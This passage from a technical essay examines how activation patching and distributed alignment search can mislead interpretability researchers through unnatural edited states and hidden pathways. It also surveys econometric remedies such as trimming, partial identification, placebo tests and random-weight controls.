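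Real MLP layers have many dimensions that could be part of such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix converts their activity into only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of that activity therefore lie in the matrix's null space, which means they have no effect on the layer's output. They can still vary with the prompt, as the first unit does.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that records name position in the Mary-and-John task. They searched MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after that layer. They measured the percentage fall in the logit difference, where a fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The patches were supposed to make the model choose the wrong name, so a large fall counts as success:

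| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing a part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction passed the equivalent checks. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

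In another test, the researchers trained DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The direction DAS found lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did. Whether the patch works therefore seems to depend more on where the layer sits than on what it learned. Any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream will probably contain a similar direction.

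The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP layer could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part. Makelov and colleagues also studied ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one layer's weights. Across layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that intervention also stopped working without its null-space part. This helps explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

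### Is it an illusion?

Several developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real discoveries about how a network responds to edits.

Their main objection is that the null-space check can flag a correct direction as an illusion. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction is clearly correct. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the direction.

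That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output exactly 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in this network can affect its single output. Both directions fail the check without rescaling and pass it with rescaling, so the check can't distinguish them in this network.

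Wu and colleagues' more general point does not depend on this calculation. There is no reason to expect the states that inputs can produce to lack a null-space component, so a faithful direction may well have one too.

They also consider the experimental evidence weak, and count a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The percentage fall in logit difference can also exaggerate a patch's effect, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. That example is less worrying for GPT-2 small, which starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A fall of 46.7% would cut those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so we shouldn't expect patching one component to flip many answers.

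The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to implement the rule "return the source's answer", and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups largely agree about where the position signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer. They disagree about how to describe the MLP direction. The layer may play no part in the task, or it may contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, in which case the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out the second possibility. In their three-unit network, rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the input, and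 Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix MLP activity with the residual stream, although these seem to do different jobs.

The disagreement is partly about what the patch is meant to measure. Wu and colleagues are right that it reveals something true about the edited network, but the "illusion" reading seems better supported as a claim about what MLP layer 8 normally contributes. Exact cancellation in every such layer would be a remarkable coincidence, and the result with random weights shows that the patch can work even if the layer has learned nothing about names.

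### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a linear map between activations and an algorithm's variables, but a network might store information nonlinearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions some map will match any given network to any given algorithm perfectly. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs produce different activations, and that the later layers can produce every possible answer from some activation.

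Roughly, if every input produces a unique activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can output an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map performs.

With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

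Linear maps may miss information that a model uses, but unrestricted maps can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. But they found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity a map needs may be evidence about the network. Linearity alone isn't a sufficient safeguard, since the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found are linear.

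### How often edits leave the natural states

Only an unnatural state can activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues' proof about patching individual coordinates shows why such states are so hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r around zero. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre.

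For the general case, suppose that patching a coordinate's value from one natural state into another always produces a natural state. We can then start from a natural state with any first value that occurs, patch in any second value that occurs in another natural state, and continue through the remaining coordinates. The result must be natural, so every combination of these values must occur. The only convex region with this property is a box aligned with the axes.

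Grant and colleagues then measured the effect of three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features.
- Boundless DAS also learns how many directions to use.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activations by their earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that points would have to move to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This shows that the methods produce unnatural states, but the researchers stress that it doesn't make the conclusions drawn from the methods wrong.

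### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures from natural states do not affect the output. If a change d lies in the null space of the next matrix M, then M(h + d) = Mh, and the later layers receive the same input. A departure can also be harmless when later layers use a number's sign but not its size. Suppose b is such a number, and is normally 4 when a is high and 1 when a is low. Combining a high a with b = 1 gives an unnatural state, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

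Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A null-space change does not undermine a claim about what a layer outputs, but it may invalidate a claim about how individual neurons contribute to that output. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could list every harmless case.

Their main example of a harmful departure is a small network that assigns inputs to class A if its score is above zero. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and adds up three units:

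- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to turn a B into an A:

| State | h | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
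| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the predicted answer, with scores that match those of natural class A states. But the first edit works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The second edit also produces an unnatural state, but it works through a unit that the network uses for class A.

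Grant and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by moving the edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural A states, where the score falls to zero. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't assign even that average to class A. The second edited state never used the hidden unit, but it also fails when moved to this point. Checking which units are active is more informative here.

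An edit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the first edit, the network still answers A when the signal is below 0.75 but answers C when it is above. No natural state gives C when the signal is below 1.25. Someone who tested the edit only with signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

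### Training edits to stay close

To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS called the counterfactual latent loss. If an edit should give one variable the value u and another the value w, they collect natural states that already have both values and average them to get a target, t. The loss for an edited state ĥ is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss is smaller when the edited state is close to the target and points in the same direction. A number ε sets how much this penalty counts relative to the usual DAS objective.

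In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. The researchers also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS has linked to a variable, using artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Training with this loss alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 between edited and natural states along the meaningful dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was above 99% for both.

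The new loss also gave better results on classes the map had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on these classes. This is encouraging, but the data were simple and the runs included different training methods, which may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

The method requires natural examples with every needed combination of values, and the average of those examples may not be a natural state. It also discourages all departures from natural states, including harmless ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways can still activate when departures are small, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

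### Planting hidden pathways

Testing a detector requires knowing which edits succeeded for the wrong reason. Nobody knows this in an ordinary model, so in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

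Each planted unit computes

ReLU(signal − threshold),

where the signal measures a late layer's input along a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the largest signal on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is always zero in natural runs and the model behaves as before. If an edit pushes the signal past the threshold, the unit affects the answer. The researchers can then switch the planted units off and repeat the edit. If the edit had produced the predicted answer but no longer does, they count it as a wrong-mechanism success.

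They planted four kinds of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

- Silent pathways use new units that write directly towards an answer.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

The study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including ordinary patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS.

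DAS often used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with one of the first three kinds of pathway present, the pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the is/are task, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 small but in 17% to 76% in the larger models. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the original model and the 32 directions in which activations vary most. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism. However, Liu and Chen designed the planted pathways to be easy to trigger, so these figures don't show how often DAS finds such pathways in ordinary models.

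In GPT-2 small, at least 98.5% of unrestricted DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on planted pathways. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways, because restricted DAS couldn't use the genuine signal instead.

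### Looking downstream of the edit

An edited state that lies far from natural ones is the obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen tested this with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC for backup heads. Here it measures how well a detector ranks wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on any task.

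Scores below 0.5 (chance) mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas genuine successes often require a larger edit. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different check, which adds the unnatural part of an edit to natural states and tests whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, too inconsistent to rely on.

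Liu and Chen's own test examines the layers after the edit:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Make the edit and note the answer.
3. Repeat the edited run, but clamp each of those neurons to its normal range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, as a share of the typical logit difference in natural runs.

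For example, if the margin for "she" is 4 in the edited model and 1 in the clamped model, and the typical margin is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A null-space change scores zero because the later neurons don't respond to it.

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model. On the same cases, scores were between 0.57 and 0.94 for a method that measured only how unusual the later activity was, so it helps to test whether the decision depends on that activity. But these are easy cases for clamping. For silent pathways in particular, clamping does almost the same thing as switching off the planted units, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success.

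In-range pathways are the real test, because no single neuron leaves its normal range. Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves the later activity onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural examples with the same answer, and then clamps it. These are the AUROC scores for in-range pathways:

| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
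|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, he/she | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, is/are | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The second version usually helps, but neither is reliable. Some rows rest on few cases, and individual results can be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and one detector's score changed by 0.21, so they report averages over many configurations.

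### Are hidden pathways common in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, adding the Mary-and-John task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They looked for successful edits with a score above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and unrestricted DAS, these edits made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and the averages for Qwen2.5-7B showed none.

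In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS had 2,232 successes with only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction excluded. None scored above 1, although restricted DAS might seem more likely to need a hidden pathway. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many directions, so DAS may still find part of it when the most obvious ones are excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the is/are task, 49 of 154 restricted successes scored above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded four, about 30% each time. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons pushed outside their usual range, rather than dormant ones. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because there is no planted pathway to switch off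 as a check. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which may distort the score.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. An ordinary model could therefore rely heavily on unusual combinations and still appear almost free of hidden pathways.

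The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only about every second layer after the edit. It would miss a pathway through attention heads or other token positions. It would probably also miss the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In that case, the unnatural step happens inside the edited layer. That layer then sends later attention heads the kind of position signal they normally receive, so the neurons in later layers may all stay within their usual ranges.

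## Econometric remedies for missing support, applied to networks

Economists who lack data for the comparison they want can narrow the question, ask about a smaller change, or report a range of answers. They can also test their methods on problems with known answers. Each remedy has a counterpart for networks, though interpretability researchers already use some and have only suggested others.

### Trimming

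An economist who wants the effect of a training programme may find that almost everyone of a certain kind took part, or almost no one did. Trimming drops such people from the data. In a group of N similar people, of whom a share e took part, the variance of the estimated effect is

σ² / (N × e × (1 − e)),

where σ² is the variance of the outcome. With 100 people, this is 0.04σ² if half of them took part, but about 1.01σ² if only one did. Groups like the second can make the overall average so imprecise that dropping them helps, even though it shrinks the sample.

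In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) work out which people to drop to get the most precise estimate. A simple rule, keeping only people whose estimated probability of treatment is between 0.1 and 0.9, is usually nearly as precise. It became a common rule of thumb after Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) published it in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*. Economists apply the rule without using the outcomes, so they can't choose whom to drop to get a particular answer.

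Dropping observations changes the estimand. In a well-known dataset on job training, the method of Crump and colleagues drops 2,363 of 2,675 people, so the result describes only the remaining 312. They admit they have no special interest in such a group, but argue that a precise answer about some people can be more useful than a vague one about everyone, for example when checking whether a drug harms anybody. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, repeat a criticism they credit to the economist Art Goldberger, that researchers who can't estimate the parameter they want come to prefer one they can estimate.

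How much data is missing also depends on the question. Li (2025), in *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support*, sorted the people in the job-training data into 72 cells by age and education. Trained people appeared in 38 cells, and 37 of those also contained untrained people to compare them with. The programme's effect on the people it trained therefore seems to be undefined in only one cell, although Li concludes that it is undefined for much of the data. Another 27 cells contained only untrained people, and these matter only for estimating how training would affect everybody. Matching people on past earnings as well would probably leave more gaps.

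Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, tries to keep estimating the effect on the whole population by raising very small estimated probabilities to a minimum that shrinks as the sample grows. In data on a heart procedure, the standard error for the effect on all patients was only 5.1% larger than the standard error from trimming at 0.1.

Ma and colleagues show that trimming can also break the guarantee of doubly robust methods, which combine a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcomes and need only one to be right. In a simulation where only the treatment model was right, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time without trimming, but 34% of the time with a trimming threshold of 0.1. Ma and colleagues correct for this by fitting a curve to estimate what the trimmed cases would have contributed. In a study of retirement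 savings plans, two people with extreme weights had made the plans appear to reduce savings by $13,042, while the corrected method estimated that the plans increased savings by $8,864.

These newer methods need probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 but not equal to either. In the two tiny networks, b always equals a, so once we know a, the probability that b takes any given value is exactly 0 or 1. Pairing each input with a value of b taken from any input gives 25 combinations. Trimming the unnatural ones leaves five, and b keeps its original value in all of them, so neither network has anything left to compare.

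A looser rule would keep edited states that are close to natural ones. If b can differ from a by at most 1, 13 of the 25 combinations remain, and the average effect of swapping b in network 1 falls from 0.8 to about 0.31. Part of that fall occurs because the remaining swaps are smaller. Guo and colleagues tried something like this by taking replacement activations from similar prompts, and their results changed little. Trimming alone is not a reliable way to separate genuine effects from artefacts, because Liu and Chen's planted pathways often worked through edits that stayed unusually close to natural states.

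### Smaller and more realistic changes

Most studies ask what would happen if everyone received a treatment, including people who never would in practice. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, asks instead what would happen if treatment became somewhat more or less likely. If a person's probability of treatment is π, the new probability is

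q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π),

which multiplies the odds of treatment by δ. With δ = 1.5, a probability of 5% becomes 7.3%, 25% becomes 33%, and 50% becomes 60%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same, so the method never needs data on treatments that couldn't have occurred.

For example, suppose there are three equally large groups. Nobody in the first group receives training, half of the second does, and everyone in the third does. If training raises earnings by $2,000 in the second group, then setting δ = 1.5 moves another 10% of that group into training and raises average earnings across all three groups by about $67. We don't need to know how training would change earnings in the other two groups.

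*Incremental causal effects*, a review by Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), presents not needing the overlap condition as a main benefit of the approach. The method still assumes that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. Kennedy also notes that the results are more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would change if a treatment became more common, but are less useful for deciding who should get it.

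For the two tiny networks, this method gives an effect of exactly zero, because it can't change any of the probabilities. That is the right answer to Kennedy's question, but it doesn't tell us what b does. A researcher could group real prompts by a rough description, such as their template, and give more weight to those on which a head is very active. This suggestion has a serious drawback: prompts that make a head active also differ in other ways, so weighting them would bring back the confounding that ablation avoids.

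Editing at random doesn't solve the problem either. In network 1, replacing b with its value on a random input raises the output by 1.2 on average when x = 3. Making the replacement in only 10% of runs cuts the average effect to 0.12, but each edited run is as unnatural as before. Smaller edits stay closer to natural states, but lowering b by just 0.1 still raises the output by 0.1 through the dormant ReLU term. Small edits limit the size of an error but don't ensure that the network uses its normal computations.

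Many patching studies already use pairs of prompts that differ very little. In network 1, taking b from x = 2 instead of x = 0 cuts the effect of patching b at x = 3 from 3 to 1. But an experiment with more similar prompts also tests less. For example, swapping the two names in a Mary-and-John sentence still leaves one name repeated, so the experiment tests less of what the heads that detect repetition do.

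### Moving edited activations back

Another option is to make a large edit and then repair the result. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic data by removing noise in small steps, as image generators often do. They trained it on a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, and built several versions for two sizes of Llama.

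To repair an edited activation, they first mix it with random noise:

noisy activation = (1 − t) × edited activation + t × noise.

They set t to 0.5, then let the diffusion model remove the noise over 20 steps. A larger t allows bigger corrections but preserves less of the original edit.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on activation steering. Strong steering often makes the text repetitive or incoherent. With the repair step, steering towards positive sentiment, particular topics and personality traits had a stronger effect at the same fluency. Using the method to repair ablated activations would be a natural next step, but the steering results don't show how well it would work. Fluent text is weak evidence that a model is computing its answer in the normal way.

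The repair also changes ordinary activations. When Luo and colleagues applied it to unedited activations in the larger Llama model, the model's loss rose by 0.051. That is much smaller than the 0.198 rise from a sparse autoencoder, but it could still hide the effect of ablating a single head. An ablation study would therefore need a control run that repairs the activations without ablating anything.

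Repairing a state also conflicts with isolating one component. In the tiny networks, zeroing b at x = 3 gives the state (3, 0). The closest natural states, (1, 1) and (2, 2), are equally far away, and moving to either one changes a as well as b. Both networks then give the same output, so the experiment no longer distinguishes them. Repairing b without considering a would leave b at zero, since zero is one of its normal values.

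The diffusion model has a similar limitation. It handles one token at one layer and receives no information about the prompt, so it may accept an activation that is ordinary in general but never occurs in that prompt. A model of whole prompts could catch more of these mismatches, but it would also tend to undo more of the edit. The loss that Grant and colleagues add to distributed alignment search keeps edits close to natural states during training, which avoids the separate repair step.

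### Reporting a range

When data and assumptions can't determine a single answer, they may still determine a range, which economists call partial identification. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply it to predicting the results of a new decision rule from records made under an old one, a common problem for companies and hospitals. The new rule may call for some actions that never occurred under the old one.

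Econometricians split the average outcome into a part that the records determine and a part that they don't. Suppose the records cover 80% of cases, the average outcome in those cases is 0.5, and every outcome must be between 0 and 1. The overall average is then between 0.4 (if all the other outcomes are 0) and 0.6 (if they are all 1).

A smoothness assumption can narrow this range. If the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases, then a case at distance d from a recorded one has an expected outcome within L × d of it. If L is 1 and the missing cases are 0.2 away from the nearest recorded case, which has an expected outcome of 0.5, the missing outcomes average between 0.3 and 0.7. The overall range then shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.54. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it. The choice of distance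 measure is also an assumption.

The same reasoning turns King and Zeng's limit on how much two models can disagree into a limit on the answer. If we could not run the tiny networks in the state (3, 0) and assumed a maximum slope of L = 1, the five natural states would limit the output there to between 0 and 3. Network 2 outputs 3, but network 1 outputs 6, because its steepest slope is about 2.24. With L = 2.24, the range is −3 to 6, which includes both outputs. We could not have learned from natural runs that L = 1 was wrong for network 1, but one edited run is enough to show it. Smoothness bounds are therefore less useful for networks than for economics, except perhaps when there are too many combinations of components to test.

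*Identification and Extrapolation with Instrumental Variables* (Mogstad and Torgovitsky, 2017) shows how to combine assumptions with data to narrow the range of possible treatment effects. An instrument is something that influences who gets a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. In the paper's running example, based loosely on an experiment in Kenya, families receive subsidies of different sizes for mosquito nets. Researchers can use the subsidies to learn how nets affect malaria among families who buy one only because of the subsidy, but they learn much less about families who would buy one anyway or would need a bigger subsidy.

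The authors simulated the data, so the true effect is available for comparison. Among all those who bought a net, it reduced the risk of malaria by about 37 percentage points. These are the ranges they calculated for this effect:

| Assumptions and data | Change in malaria risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No assumption about how risk varies with eagerness to buy | −58.7 to +15.4 |
| Risk follows a flexible curve (a ninth-degree polynomial) | −53.7 to +4.9 |
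| Risk follows a simpler curve (a fourth-degree polynomial) | −49.4 to −7.3 |
| The flexible curve, with less eager buyers at lower risk | −46.7 to −15.9 |
| The same, using two more summaries of the data | −41.4 to −27.5 |

The first range doesn't show whether nets help, and the last is about a fifth as wide. Mogstad and Torgovitsky describe the trade-off as "no free lunch", because a narrower range requires stronger assumptions, more information or a less ambitious question. If no curve both satisfies the assumptions and fits the data, the range is empty, which shows that at least one assumption is false.

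For a network, a researcher could report the range of effects over all the replacement values that seem reasonable. At x = 3, the tiny networks give:

| Values allowed for b | Change in network 1's output | Change in network 2's output |
|---|---|---|
| Any value it takes on a natural input (0 to 4) | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Values within 1 of its normal value (2 to 4) | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Only values that occur when a = 3 | 0 | 0 |

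Reporting the range of effects across replacement values would be more informative than reporting only the effect of 3 from zero ablation or only the effect of 1 from mean ablation. It would also have helped with the circuits Oskin tested, which looked far more successful with zeros than with resampled values. Researchers sometimes compare two or three replacement values, but treating the results as a range is mostly a proposal.

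The two ranges mean different things. Nets have one average effect on the people who bought them, and the economist's range reflects our uncertainty about its size. In network 1, we know the exact effect of each replacement. We get a range, from 0 to 3, only because "the effect of removing b" doesn't specify which replacement to use. The midpoint is not a best guess, and b's contribution to the natural output need not be in the range. As with the nets, the range may be too wide to be useful, and anyone who wants a narrower one has to defend their choice of allowed values.

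### Tests with known answers

Economists learned a lot about their methods from a 1970s job-training experiment, the National Supported Work programme. It offered up to a year of training to randomly chosen people with very poor job prospects. The experiment showed that training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women in the samples that LaLonde (1986) used in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*.

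LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys and applied the methods economists used when they had no experiment. Many of these methods failed to reproduce the experimental results. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. The comparison groups were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before training began, the trainees earned about $3,000 on average, while the men in the two surveys earned $14,000 and $19,000. Checking how well each model fitted the data gave little guidance about which estimate to believe.

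In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba came much closer to the experimental result for a subset of the men by using only survey respondents who resembled the trainees. Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with several modern methods and found that the methods mostly agree when overlap is good.

They then ran a placebo test, estimating the effect of training on what people earned before it began. Training couldn't have changed those earnings, so the estimate should have been about zero. It generally wasn't, which suggests that the trainees and the comparison group still differed in ways the data didn't record, and that the methods shared a false assumption even though good overlap had made them agree.

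Agreement between ablation methods deserves the same caution. Li and Subramani found that the effects of zero and mean ablation were highly correlated, but both methods could be triggering the same hidden pathway. For example, both raise the output of network 1 at x = 3 through the dormant ReLU term.

Placebo tests are easy to adapt, and interpretability researchers have used close equivalents, such as Huang's arithmetic problems and Han and Kim's control area outside the ventricle. These tests aren't quite as clean as Imbens and Xu's, because we can't be certain that the true effect is zero. For example, a head might really be useful for both copying and arithmetic.

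Researchers can also use benchmark networks with known circuits, such as the transformers compiled with Tracr and the models with Liu and Chen's planted pathways. Making these benchmarks realistic is difficult. Most of the Tracr models, for example, have no interaction between components. LaLonde's comparison was valuable partly because the survey groups differed from the trainees in ways that real comparison groups often do. A good network benchmark would similarly include backup heads, shared components and states that never occur on natural inputs.

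### Random networks as controls

Even when nobody knows the right answer for a real model, researchers can check that their method finds nothing in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and it hadn't corrected for this.

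Their proposed check is to repeat an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If T measures how well the explanation fits, and B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as in the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely produce such a good result.

They tried this on probes of BERT, an earlier language model. Probes on every layer told positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layers of 20 random copies. Even a random network preserves some information about which words a review contains, and this may be enough for the probe to work. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

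The negative result is weaker than it sounds because, with only 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one copy matches the trained model, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. More copies would make real differences easier to detect, and the trained model's later layers did show a growing advantage over those of the random copies.

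The authors propose the same test for circuits, with faithfulness as T, but their own experiments cover only probes. Applying the test to ablation is difficult in practice because a random network can't do the Mary-and-John task, so its logit difference is close to zero. The usual faithfulness score divides by that difference, so it could be extremely high or low for no good reason. Comparing a circuit with random sets of components in the trained network avoids this problem, as Huang did for individual heads.

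Makelov and colleagues used a more targeted random-weight control for distributed alignment search, involving only one MLP layer. Méloux and colleagues themselves call such controls a very low bar. A result that depends on a network's training may still come from a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

### Stating assumptions and trying to break one

The remaining remedy is to state what a conclusion depends on, then look for evidence against it. The salmon paper proposes that each study specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. An ablation study also needs to state the assumptions that connect edited runs to natural ones. None of the papers Lin and Liu audited had a section dedicated to these assumptions.

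A short template would be enough for most claims. Here it is for a name mover in GPT-2 small, using the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 9 in layer 9 contributes little to choosing the right name. |
| Estimand | The head's average contribution to the logit difference on ordinary Mary-and-John sentences |
| Evidence | Giving the head its value from a corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. |
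| Assumptions | The code changes only this head. The head's effect doesn't depend on what the other components are doing. The edit triggers no hidden pathway. |
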